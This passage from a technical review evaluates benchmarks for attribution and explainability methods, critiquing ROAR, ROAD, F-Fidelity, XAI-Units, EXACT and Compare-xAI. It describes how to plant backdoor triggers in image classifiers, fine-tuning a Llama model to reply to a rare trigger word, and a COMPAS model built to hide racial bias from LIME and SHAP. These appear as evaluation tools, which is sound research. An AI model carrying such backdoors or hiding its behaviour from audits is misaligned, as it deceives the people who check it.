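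| How the evaluator chose the pixels | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68% | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random ranking | 63.53% | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94% | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Plain gradient | 66.75% | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38% | 59.76% | 75.69% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (on the gradient) | 11.09% | 12.40% | 8.34% |
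| VarGrad (on the gradient) | 10.41% | 9.23% | 15.69% |

Three of the most widely used methods did worse than a random ranking, and ordinary SmoothGrad was no better. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy estimates before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, both beat the random ranking by a wide margin. The paper states that the three basic methods did worse than random at every level of removal, but its full results show Guided Backpropagation slightly ahead of random at 10% removal on all three datasets.

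Part of the failure comes from how the team ranked pixels. They sorted them by signed attribution, so a pixel with a large negative value counted as one of the least important. When they squared the same attributions before ranking, the basic methods did slightly better than random, which is much less alarming than the headline result.

The more serious objection is that ROAR tests a different model from the one the attributions explain. Suppose cough and fever always occur together in the training data, and the original model uses only cough. A correct explanation ranks cough first. When the evaluator removes cough and retrains, the new model learns to use fever, so accuracy doesn't fall and the correct explanation gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant features. They test several levels of removal because they expect accuracy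 to fall sharply once the last redundant copy is gone. But such a fall shows only that the data contain redundant features, not which of them the original model was using.

*GANMEX* (2020) treats ROAR mainly as a test of whether a method finds the key features of a dataset. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) describes a dilemma in which deleting features without retraining shifts the inputs away from the training data, while retraining changes the function that the evaluator set out to examine.

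### Hiding the deleted region: ROAD

A retrained network can also infer the answer from the shape of the deleted region. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good attribution method marks the object, and the evaluator paints over it. If the object was on the left, the retrained network predicts "left" from the position of the grey patch. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good explanation a poor score.

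They separate the two sources of information with an identity:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Here *x′* is the altered image, *C* is the class, and *M* is the mask, which records which pixels the evaluator replaced. I(A; B) is mutual information, which measures how much *A* reveals about *B*, and a bar means "given". The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The evaluator wants to measure only I(x′; C | M), the information in the surviving pixels. I(M; C) is the information about the class in the mask itself, and the last term offsets it. If every deleted pixel has the same colour, reserved for deletion, a network can recover the mask from the image, so the last term is zero and nothing offsets I(M; C).

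Their method, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes the mask hard to see by filling each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. In their experiments, removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first ranked methods more consistently with this filling than with a fixed colour. They also found that skipping retraining changed the results little and cut computation by up to 99%. Without retraining, ROAD tests the original model, which avoids the main objection to ROAR.

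ROAD assumes instead that the filled-in patch carries no useful evidence. Neighbouring pixels often predict a missing one well, so the filling may restore part of what the evaluator meant to remove. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found this problem with a cruder filling. Covering each segment of an image with its own average colour hid less from a classifier than covering all segments with one fixed colour, and the problem grew as the segments got smaller.

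ROAR and ROAD are also biased towards compact deletions. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, first compared two ways of deleting pixels at random from CUB-200, another set of bird photographs. A retrained network was right 71.0% of the time after half the pixels, scattered over the image, were deleted, but 28.2% of the time after one random rectangle of the same area was deleted. ROAR would score the rectangle as far better, even though neither method uses any information about a model.

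They then blurred existing heatmaps with a standard filter. Blurring can't add information about the model, since the filter's only input is the heatmap, but it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78 of 81. This casts some doubt on the results of the two methods that scored best on ROAR, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. Some of the two methods' lead may therefore come from the shape of the deletions, though neither team measured how much.

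Song and colleagues also construct a case in which an explanation with no information about the model gets the best ROAR score. An image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and its label is the colour of the first pixel. A model may rely on either pixel, and an accurate explanation identifies the one the model uses. If models of both kinds are equally common, accurate explanations remove the first pixel only half the time. A program that always picks the first pixel gets the best score because it removes the information about the label every time.

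### Fine-tuning once: F-Fidelity

Another repair is to prepare the model for missing features before evaluating any explanation. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the trained model on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, up to a fixed share β of each input. Because this choice doesn't depend on any attribution method, the model can't learn to predict the class from a particular method's masks. One fine-tuned copy works for every method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each.

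The evaluator then removes a random fraction of the top *s* features, never more than a share β of the whole input. If β is 10% and the explanation covers 40% of an image, removing half of that region would delete 20% of the image, so the cap reduces the fraction to a quarter. The score is the accuracy on intact inputs minus the accuracy after removal. A good explanation has a high score when the removed features come from the top *s* and a low score when they come from the rest.

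To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the output of existing attribution methods, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. They report that F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier metrics on images, time series and text. Ordinary deletion sometimes scored completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer. The test is a sensible minimum, but a benchmark must also compare undamaged methods that answer different questions, which is a different and harder task than detecting noise in one method's output.

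F-Fidelity assumes that the fine-tuned copy relies on the same features as the original. Training on inputs with missing parts pushes a network to rely on more features, so this assumption may fail where redundancy is high. The cap also limits how many features are removed but not how they are arranged. Random pixels removed from one small object still form a cluster, and such clusters may have been rare during fine-tuning.

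For text, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) removes the gap between the copy and the original. It fine-tunes RoBERTa, a language model, with masked words from the start, and uses the same model for the task, the explanations and the test. Performance didn't suffer on any of the 16 datasets. But the evaluator must control how the model is trained, so an auditor who receives a finished model can't use this approach.

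### Separating the order from the filling

A deletion test combines two choices: the order in which features disappear, often called pixel flipping on images, and the occlusion strategy, which is how the evaluator fills the gaps. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) studied these separately. According to Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, they found that the ranking of six attribution methods varied with the filling, and proposed a combined measure, Symmetric Relevance Gain:

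SRG = insertion score − deletion score

Subtracting one score from the other should cancel distortions that affect both equally, and the rankings in their tests did become more stable. But the measure assumes the distortions are equal, and it can't cancel a real difference between references. In the cough-and-fever model with reference (0,0), SRG is +3.3 for the ranking with Cough first and −3.3 for the ranking with Fever first. With reference (1,0), the values are −26.7 and +26.7, so changing the reference still changes which ranking scores higher.

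Picard and colleagues tested SRG with a wider set of ten reference values and 12 attribution methods. The ranking still depended on the reference value. They suggest the earlier tests looked stable because none of the reference values used in them removed much information.

### *Back to the Baseline*

Their own argument begins with a linear model, so strange neural network behaviour can't explain the result. The model is f = 2a + b, with input a = 1, b = 5. Setting a feature to zero lowers the output by its weight times its value, 2 for *a* and 5 for *b*, so the best deletion order starts with *b*. Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all give this order. If the evaluator instead subtracts 0.5 from each deleted feature, the drops depend only on the weights. They are 1 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, so the best order starts with *a*, which is the order given by the plain gradient and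 SmoothGrad.

Picard and colleagues prove the same contrast for linear models in general, comparing a zero reference with random noise added to the feature. Their proof gets the direction of the ranking wrong. The noise lies between 0 and 1, so it raises features by 0.5 on average, and the reverse of the gradient's order would get the lowest deletion score. Their conclusion still holds, because the best order depends on the weights alone under noise and on the weights times the values under a zero reference.

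In the main experiment, they used a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 images. They repeated the deletion test with 11 references: zero, a random colour, two kinds of random noise, the average colour of the dataset, the average colour of the image, the median colour, two ways of shuffling pixels, and two ways of scrambling the image's frequencies. The ranking of methods changed substantially from one reference to another. It also changed substantially on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, which they tested with nine references and 6,000 explanations. They present these changes as charts of ranks, so the disagreement is hard to express as a single number.

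Insertion looked much better, because its ranking of methods barely changed between references on the ResNet50, with 14,000 explanations. But insertion starts from an image that consists entirely of the reference, and about 80% of its score built up while the image was still far out of distribution, whereas about 80% of the deletion score built up while the image was still close to normal. Picard and colleagues infer that insertion favours whichever method gets the network out of this out-of-distribution state in the fewest steps. If they are right, the stability of insertion's ranking is not evidence that it measures faithfulness.

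They propose two tests for a good reference. It should remove information, which they measure by the fall in the model's raw class scores. It should also keep the image in distribution, which they measure by the distance from the image's internal representation to the nearest one from the training data. None of the existing references did well on both. Those that removed more information also pushed images further out of distribution. Several weren't even empty, since the network still predicted some class with high confidence for an image made only of the reference.

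They also object to filling the gap with a modern image generator. Their example is a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. An accurate explanation marks the snow, the evaluator deletes it, and the generator uses the rest of the picture to fill the gap with new snow. The classifier's output hardly changes, so the accurate explanation gets a bad score.

The proposed reference is a single image for each model, used for every photograph. It is optimized to bring all activations in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible, so the final layer receives almost no input and returns little more than its built-in offsets. To keep the image natural-looking, the optimization fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset average and adjusts only the phases, which determine where the patterns fall. On the ResNet50, this reference removed information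 more efficiently than existing ones while keeping images closer to the training data.

Picard and colleagues show an improvement on those two measures, but they don't show that the new reference ranks attribution methods more correctly, which would need a case with a known answer. They also note that the search may not find the best possible image. Even if an image is neutral as a whole, a patch of it may not be neutral when placed in a photograph of a dog. Each network also has its own reference, so a comparison across networks would change both the model and the reference.

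### Removing the most or the least relevant features first

An evaluator can also remove the features ranked least relevant first, in which case a good explanation should keep the model's accuracy high for as long as possible. Duan, Li and colleagues, in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, compared the two removal orders in their Meta-Rank benchmark. It covers eight attribution methods, six convolutional networks and four image datasets, in 26 combinations of network, dataset and removal order.

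They computed the rank correlation between the two orders for nine pairs of network and dataset. None exceeded 0.8, their threshold for strong agreement. The threshold is strict, since moving just one of the eight methods four places puts the correlation below it. Some disagreement is also legitimate, for the same reason that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree. But the rankings were also unstable when only the network changed, with strong agreement in 2 of 18 comparisons, and when only the dataset changed, with strong agreement in 5 of 18. They were steady only between later stages of the same training run.

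ROAD didn't help here. Duan and colleagues found no strong correlation between any two of four test cases that differed in network, dataset or removal order. This doesn't contradict Rong and colleagues, who had tested fewer networks and datasets, but it limits how far their result generalizes.

Meta-Rank pools all 26 cases. For each pair of methods, it calculates how often one beats the other, converts that share into log-odds, and solves for one score per method. Gradient×Input came first with 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. Deconvolution, an early method that traces signals back through a network, came last with −3.97.

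Duan and colleagues hope that the bias from deletion will average out over a varied set of cases. That is plausible for distortions that differ from case to case, but adding cases would not remove a distortion common to all 26. The way the benchmark deletes pixels is a likely source of such a distortion. If it replaced them with zeros, a common default, then by Picard and colleagues' linear argument, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, the two methods at the top of the leaderboard, should have an advantage. Running the same 26 cases with a different reference value would show how much of their lead depends on that choice.

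## Tests where the right explanation is known

Picard and colleagues had no known answer to check their new reference value against. Other researchers construct cases where they know which features matter, then score every method against this known answer, which they call the ground truth.

Researchers can know the right explanation in three ways. They can generate the data themselves, so they know which features carry information about the label. They can set a network's weights by hand, so they know what it computes. Or they can train a network to react to a planted cue and check that the cue changes its output.

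### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of one photo collection and pasted them at random positions into scenes from another. Their dataset, BAM, has ten kinds of object, ten kinds of scene and 100,000 images covering every combination. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

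They then checked what each network relied on. The object network was right 91.1% of the time on the full images, 93.1% when grey replaced the scene, and 9.7%, about chance, when the object was missing. The scene network was right 94.0% of the time on the full images, 95.5% without the objects and 9.8% without the scenes. So the pasted object matters far more to the object network than to the scene network. This doesn't give a correct value for any pixel, so BAM's three scores only make comparisons:

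- The model contrast score is the average attribution on the object for the object network, minus the same average for the scene network.
- The input dependence rate concerns the scene network. It is the share of images in which a region gets less attribution when an object covers it than when the scene is visible.
- The input independence rate uses a dog-like patch, adjusted until adding it barely changes the network's output. It is the share of images in which the patch changes the region's attribution by less than 10%.

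Grad-CAM had the best contrast score of the six heatmap methods in the main comparison. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on input dependence. Most of the other methods gave the harmless patch much more attribution in over 80% of images. The plain gradient did well on both input scores but poorly on contrast, so the ranking depended on which score was used, even within one dataset.

A finer version of the test varied how useful the object was. When a dog appeared in every bamboo forest and in no other scene, the network learned to use it as a cue. Its accuracy on bamboo forests was 97% with the dog and 78% without. When dogs appeared in all ten kinds of scene, the figures were 95% and 93%. As the dog became less useful, Grad-CAM generally attributed less to it, while Guided Backpropagation outlined it every time.

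The input independence rate makes the doubtful assumption that a patch is unimportant to the network if adding it leaves the output unchanged. The network may be ignoring the patch, but the patch may also hide useful scenery and supply equally strong evidence of its own, in which case an accurate explanation should mark it as important.

### Data generated from a known recipe

*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype platform that ranks attribution methods on a leaderboard after researchers submit their code. Its first datasets hide Tetris-like shapes in noisy images. In the simplest task, a T near the top left marks one class and an L near the bottom right marks the other. The correct explanation is all the pixels in both positions, since a missing T is as informative as a visible L. Another dataset adds artificial lesions to brain scans of healthy adults, and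 the network has to tell round lesions from irregular ones.

EXACT has three scores. Precision is the share of the *k* pixels with the highest attributions that fall inside the true region, where *k* is the size of that region. The second score measures how far the attribution would have to move to cover the region evenly. The third is the share of all attribution that falls inside the region. According to Clark and colleagues, earlier studies with such data found that popular methods often struggled to beat random attributions and could do worse than an edge detector.

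The recipe shows which pixels are informative, but a trained network may use only some of them. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation highlighting only those pixels would be equally correct. Their third score allows for this, because attribution on half of the T still falls inside the true region. None of the scores allows for a network that uses something outside that region.

The image tests in *XAI-Units* place shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds that give no clue to the label. Three methods put about 95% of their attribution on the object for a convolutional network, but only 68% to 71% for a vision transformer. The lower scores could mean either that the methods made mistakes or that the transformer really used the background.

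The FunnyBirds benchmark tests the model more directly. Its birds are computer-generated, so an evaluator can remove a whole part, such as the beak, and see how the network's output changes. The benchmark also converts each explanation, whatever its form, into an importance value for each part. For a heatmap, summing the values over each part favours large parts, while averaging them can favour a small part with a few bright pixels.

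### Networks built by hand

*XAI-Units* also includes small networks with hand-set weights, so what they compute is known. Each isolates a single behaviour. The simplest returns a weighted sum. In the conflict test, one feature cancels another, as a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. In the interaction test, a yes-or-no feature changes the weight of a numerical one, as an applicant's age group might change how much salary counts towards a credit score. These tests score a method by the mean squared difference between its attribution vector and the correct one.

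Even when the network is known, the evaluator still has to define the correct attribution vector. For the weighted sum, *XAI-Units* defines each feature's correct score as the drop in output when that feature is set to zero, which is the calculation occlusion uses. When features interact, the correct scores depend on which feature the evaluator removes first.

Suppose a network multiplies an applicant's salary by 1 if the applicant is young (coded 0) and by 3 if the applicant is old (coded 1). An old applicant with a salary of 2 then scores 6.

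| Order of removal | Credit to salary | Credit to age group |
|---|---|---|
| Salary first (the benchmark's rule) | 6 − 0 = 6 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Age group first | 2 − 0 = 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Average of both (Shapley values) | 4 | 2 |

The benchmark's answer gives age group no credit, although a young applicant with the same salary would score only 2. In the conflict test, the benchmark instead removes the yes-or-no feature first. If that feature cancels another one worth 5 points, the correct vector is 5 for the cancelled feature and −5 for the yes-or-no feature. Removing them in the opposite order would give both features 0.

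The table below shows the errors on the hand-built networks, where lower is better.

| Method | Weighted sum | Conflict | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 |

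The team attributes the gradient-based methods' errors on conflicts to gradients that fall to zero, which leaves both features with no credit. Someone who wants to know that a drug is masking a fever would call this a failure, but zero for both is exactly right if the cancelled feature is removed first. In the two worked examples, reversing the benchmark's removal orders would favor the gradient-based answer on conflicts and Shapley values on interactions, the opposite of the published result.

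Another test has a flawed formula. It covers features whose zero value is meaningful, such as a heart rate of 0, and the paper says a good method should give them non-zero attributions. But the test's ground truth is the change in output when the feature is set to zero, which is always zero for a feature that is already zero. Gradient×Input also gives such a feature zero attribution, so its large error on this test, 11.9, must come from features with other values.

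The benchmark's most convincing result doesn't depend on the order in which features are removed. In one network, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they can't affect the predicted probabilities and should get no credit. Six of the seven method variants had an error of 0.000, but DeepLIFT averaged 62.9 in the Captum toolkit. The team traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applies to probabilities, whereas the original DeepLIFT paper recommends applying it to the raw class scores. Correcting this reduced the error to 0.000.

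In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) built an image network by hand. It detects small patterns, combines them with AND, OR and NOT, and assigns a class according to which patterns appear where. They traced each class score back through the weights to the pixels to get the ground truth. On a combined score from 0 to 1 that takes account of signs, Integrated Gradients reached 0.94, Gradient×Input 0.90, Grad-CAM 0.46 and LIME 0.41.

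Part of that lead probably comes from the definition of the ground truth. Brandt and colleagues multiply a pattern's traced influence by the pixel's value where the pattern supports the class. Gradient×Input has the same form, and Integrated Gradients with a zero reference is close to it. XAI-Bench, a set of synthetic tables, favours one kind of answer more explicitly, since its metrics include the distance from Shapley values.

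The failures are more informative than the ranking. Some of the network's classes depend on the absence of a pattern, and none of the 14 methods fully showed this. Grad-CAM also highlighted every copy of a pattern when only the copy in one position mattered. *BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027), a successor presented in August 2026, reports both weaknesses again in synthetic networks that include a vision transformer.

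### A trigger planted in a trained network

The backdoor benchmark by Yang and colleagues keeps the network trained and controls one thing it has learned. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears. The test has five steps:

1. Add a trigger, such as a faint watermark, to some of the training images and change their labels to a target class.
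2. Retrain the network on the mixture. Check that it still classifies clean images correctly and that the trigger switches its answer to the target class. In the team's networks the switch worked up to 100% of the time.
3. Ask an attribution method to explain the target class for an image with the trigger.
4. Take a fixed share of the pixels, those with the highest attributions, and replace them with the same pixels from the clean image.
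5. Run the network again. If the method found the trigger, the network should return to the true class.

This repair avoids much of the trouble with reference values. The replacement pixels come from the same photograph, so the repaired image lies between two kinds of image that the network saw in training. The main score is the share of repaired images that the network still assigns to the target class. A second score, trigger recall, is the share of the trigger's pixels that the method selected. If the network reacts only to one corner of the watermark, an explanation that correctly marks just that corner will have low recall, even though repairing those pixels restores the true class.

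Yang and colleagues tested nine methods on three image datasets. Methods that use plain or integrated gradients generally beat Grad-CAM and FullGrad, which rely on coarser maps. Plain-gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10, and integration methods did best on a traffic-sign dataset. All nine were better at lowering the target class's score than at restoring the true class's score.

Grad-CAM was one of the best methods on BAM but belonged to the weaker group here, probably because the planted features differ in size. BAM's objects were a third to a half the size of the scene, which suits a coarse heatmap, while a trigger can require pixel-level detail. Tests with a known answer therefore don't produce one ranking either, because the size of the planted feature affects which methods score well.

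Yang and colleagues also left several of the most popular methods out of the comparison, excluding LIME, SHAP and occlusion as unreliable and slow, and DeepLIFT for violating mathematical axioms. For the methods they kept, they used early results from the same benchmark to choose settings for each family, such as whether to ignore the signs of attributions. This prevents a method from scoring poorly because of an unsuitable default, but it also means they tested each family with settings chosen to score well on this benchmark.

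### Should an explanation credit a suppressor?

Ground truth from data and ground truth from a model can contradict each other even when the model is perfect. Suppose a laboratory instrument adds the same random drift to every reading in a session. Input x1 is the reading of a patient's sample (the true level plus the drift), and input x2 is the reading of a blank sample (the drift alone). The model subtracts x2 from x1 to get the true level. The four cases below are equally common.

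| True level | Drift | Patient's sample (x1) | Blank (x2) | Model: x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The blank alone gives no information about the patient, whose true level is equally likely to be 0 or 10 whatever the blank reads. But the model needs it, because a sample reading of 10 is ambiguous without it. The best model that uses only x1 is right 75% of the time, while the full model is always right. Statisticians call an input like x2 a suppressor because it improves predictions by removing noise from another input.

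For the patient in the last row, occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all return (20, −10) when the reference is (0,0). The blank's attribution is half the size of the sample's and has the opposite sign.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that this is a serious fault. They want a non-zero attribution to imply that the feature is statistically associated with the target, a condition they call the statistical association property. Shapley values, LIME, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and counterfactual explanations all violate it. Their medical example is a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may need age to interpret the reading. A doctor who sees a high attribution for age might reject a good model or wrongly conclude that age affects the disease.

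They add that faithfulness metrics can't detect this fault because they have it too. In the laboratory example, setting every blank to zero makes the model wrong in two of the four cases, and retraining without the blank lowers accuracy to 75%. A removal test and a retraining test would therefore both reward a method for crediting x2.

The case for crediting the blank is that an explanation should describe the model, and the model uses the blank. If someone mistypes the blank's reading, the output will be wrong. A developer who removed x2 because its attribution was zero would lose a quarter of the model's accuracy. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may want the set of all features a model uses, and that most attribution methods are designed to provide it.

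The two answers correspond to two kinds of change. The blank looks irrelevant if the instrument drifts further, because both readings rise by the same amount and the output stays the same. It looks important if only its recorded value changes, because the output then changes too. Methods exist for each kind of change. Pattern, which Haufe and colleagues recommend, relates each input separately to the output of a linear model. In the laboratory example, it gives 1 for the sample and 0 for the blank.

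Benchmark designers have to choose which of these answers to count as correct. *XAI-Units* uses a weighted-sum rule, which makes (20, −10) exactly right for the last patient. In EXACT, some of the noisy backgrounds are smooth, so pixels next to a shape contain information about the noise on top of it. These pixels are suppressors, and EXACT counts any attribution on them as an error. A method that always describes the model's arithmetic accurately could therefore score perfectly on *XAI-Units* and badly on EXACT.

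The statistical association property isn't a complete standard for correctness either. Haufe and colleagues describe it as necessary but not sufficient, and a program that returned zero for every feature would satisfy it. It can also be too strict. In one EXACT task, each image contains both shapes, each added to or subtracted from the background, and the class depends on whether the two signs match. Taken alone, each shape is added equally often in both classes, so none of its pixels is associated with the class. Applied literally, the property would rule out crediting any of these pixels, yet EXACT, which comes from a team that overlaps with Haufe's, counts them all as correct.

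How often this matters in practice is uncertain. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says the effect is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. It recommends simulations with realistic data from the field in question.

### Do results on small cases carry over?

The main objection to all these tests is that real networks are larger and messier than the constructed cases. Yang and Kim reply that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. The *XAI-Units* team also trained ordinary networks, with three hidden layers of 100 units, on the same tasks, which provides a partial check.

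Some failures on the hand-built networks did not appear on the trained ones. On the OR task, Gradient×Input had an error of 3.287 on the hand-built network, about 50 times LIME's 0.064. On the trained network, which had learned the task almost perfectly, their errors were 0.066 and 0.063. On the conflict task, sampled Shapley values had the lowest error on the hand-built network, but Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were slightly ahead on the trained one. The team suspects that training spreads a conflict over many neurons, so fewer gradients fall to zero.

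A test with language models gave a more mixed result. The *XAI-Units* team fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained a rare word, then scored five methods on how much attribution that word received. They trained one copy so heavily to give this reply that its accuracy on school maths problems fell to 8.0%, while the other kept its original ability, at 50.8%. The method that removes one word at a time scored a perfect 1.000 on the first copy and 0.078 on the second. Although the high scores didn't carry over to the second copy, the ranking may have. The five methods finished in the same order on both copies, but the gaps between them on the second were smaller than the variation within each method's scores.

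Yang and Kim's reply is therefore too strong as a general rule. A failure on a small case, such as a test in Compare-xAI, does disprove any claim that a method works for every model. Whether the method is likely to fail on other models depends on the cause of the failure. Gradient×Input's formula gives zero to every zero-valued feature in a network of any size. The Captum error could affect anyone who used the same default settings with DeepLIFT. The failure on OR probably came from the gradients of one hand-built network, and it nearly disappeared in a trained network.

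## From many tests to one score

Compare-xAI, which Belaid and colleagues released in 2022, combines the results of up to 22 tests into a single score for each attribution method. It is the fullest attempt at such a score, and its published results are detailed enough to show how each step of the scoring affects the ranking.

### How Compare-xAI selects and runs its tests

Each test consists of a dataset, a model and a pattern that a correct explanation should show, such as a higher attribution for Cough than for Fever. Belaid and colleagues took all their tests from earlier papers and applied four further rules:

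1. Each test checks one requirement that a user might have.
2. No two tests detect the same fault.
3. A test looks for a pattern, such as which feature ranks first, and not for exact values.
4. A test stays out if two opposite explanations could both be correct.

The second rule stops a single fault from lowering a method's score several times, but it gives a fault that affects most users no more weight than a rare one.

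The fourth rule avoids disputes like the one over suppressors. But disputed cases are often the ones where methods differ most, so the remaining tests may not distinguish the methods. One test uses the model A AND (B OR C) and passes any method that ranks A first. When all three features are present, occlusion gives (1, 0, 0) and Shapley values give (0.67, 0.17, 0.17). Both pass, although only Shapley values give B and C any credit.

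The rule is also hard to apply. In another test, the model adds two yes-or-no features drawn from an uneven distribution, and a method must give them equal importance to pass. Suppose half of the people have the first feature and a tenth have the second. Equal importance is a reasonable answer because the features have the same weight in the formula. But the first feature varies more, so it accounts for more of the variation in the model's output. A method could measure each feature's contribution relative to the average person, then average the size of those contributions across everyone. It would give 0.50 and 0.18, which is also a reasonable answer, but it would fail the test.

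Belaid and colleagues run each method once, with its default settings and without fixing the random seed, because many data scientists use the tools that way. Testing the defaults can catch faults that affect ordinary users, such as the DeepLIFT error in Captum. However, about half of the methods have at least one on-off setting, so a low score may reflect a poor default more than a poor method. Readers also can't tell from a single run how much of a score is due to chance. The team says that averaging over several tests keeps the results stable, but this doesn't help in a category with only one test.

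### Five categories and one average

Every test gives a score between 0 and 1, and the tests fall into five categories. Fidelity is the benchmark's name for faithfulness. Fragility concerns whether someone can deliberately fool the explanation, and stability concerns small changes in the data or the model. Simplicity concerns whether a user can easily reason from the explanation, for instance because unused features get zero attribution. Stress tests use large inputs, such as images or long texts. The overall score is the average of the five category scores.

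The team first considered a much stricter rule. One method would rank above another only if it scored at least as well on every test, took no longer on any of them, and supported every model and explanation type the other did. With so many tests, this rule would leave most pairs of methods unranked, so they settled for ranking methods by average score.

No method passed every test. Half of the methods had overall scores between 0.70 and 0.85. The team attributes this narrow range to most methods working in a similar way. Scores varied far more by category, with a method's best and worst categories 71.9 percentage points apart on average. The median method failed 17.6% of its tests outright and partly failed another 38.7%.

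On average, methods were eligible for only 12.3 tests, because many methods work only with certain models or produce only certain outputs. The table shows some of the sample results Belaid and colleagues published as a proof of concept. TreeSHAP is a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. A dash means the method has no score in that category.

| Method | Tests | Fidelity | Fragility | Stability | Simplicity | Stress | Overall |
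|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 17 | 89.0% | 0% | 99.7% | 98.5% | 40.9% | 82.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 15 | 100% | 11.1% | 85.6% | 100% | 100% | 79.3% |
| Permutation | 13 | 100% | 11.1% | 84.3% | 100% | 100% | 79.1% |
| TreeSHAP | 11 | 64.0% | – | 84.3% | – | – | 74.2% |
| Exact Shapley values | 12 | 100% | 11.1% | 84.3% | 100% | – | 73.9% |
| Random attributions | 22 | 12.9% | 50.0% | 30.7% | 0% | 33.3% | 31.7% |

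### Why LIME came first

LIME ranks first because of what looks like an averaging mistake. Its five category scores average 65.6%, but the published figure is 82.0%, which leaves out its 0% for fragility. The average for random attributions also leaves out a zero and should be 25.4%. The software probably treated scores of 0 as missing results.

With the zero included, LIME falls from first to eighth of the 11 methods in the published sample. The mistake also means that a method's overall score can fall when it does better on a test. If LIME had scored 11.1% on fragility, as KernelSHAP did, its published overall score would have dropped to 67.8%.

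Missing categories distort the ranking even when the averages are calculated correctly. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, so it should not explain a model better than the exact values do, but it scores 79.3% and they score 73.9%. Almost all of this gap comes from the stress category, where KernelSHAP got 100% and the exact calculation has no score. On the four categories they share, KernelSHAP averages 74.2%, nearly the same as the exact values.

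TreeSHAP also ranks just above exact Shapley values. Its average covers only fidelity and stability, where it averages 74.2% and the exact values average 92.2%. TreeSHAP ranks higher because it has no fragility score, since the fragility test uses a model it can't explain. Even within a shared category, two methods may have been scored on different tests. A method can therefore get a higher overall score by missing the tests that are hardest for it.

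### How much one test can count

The fragility test uses a model built to hide its bias. The model relies on race when an input matches a real record in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, and follows a fair rule for any other input. LIME and KernelSHAP alter the record to see how the output changes, so the outputs they collect come mostly from the fair rule, and they rank race too low. A method gets full marks if it ranks race first, and fewer the lower it ranks race.

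Random attributions scored 50%, well above LIME's 0% and KernelSHAP's 11.1%. The attack can't affect random attributions because they don't depend on the model, so their score depends on where race lands in a random order. The attack does expose a real weakness in LIME and KernelSHAP, and an auditor who suspects a company of hiding discrimination should know about it. But a developer examining their own model has little reason to fear such an attack, and the overall score gives this test the same weight for both.

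The paper's list of sample tests has six for fidelity and one for fragility. If those were all the tests in the two categories, each fidelity test would determine 3.3% of the overall score and the fragility test would determine 20%.

Averaging all the tests directly would create a different imbalance, because each property's weight would depend on how many tests researchers had written for it. In Quantus, the toolkit with 27 metrics, faithfulness would count for a third of the total and randomisation for 7%.

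The overall score also depends on how the tests are grouped. The 2023 version of Compare-xAI has 11 tests and only four categories. It drops the simplicity category and moves that category's test for unused features to fidelity. Exact Shapley values had scored 100% in both categories, so merging them would lower the 2022 overall score from 73.9% to 65.1%, even with the same explanations.

The new version also has a fragility test with two perfectly correlated features. A method gets full marks for crediting only one of them and none for crediting both equally. If the model uses both features, equal credit is easy to defend, so this test seems to break the benchmark's own rule against debatable answers.

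### A score for comprehensibility without readers

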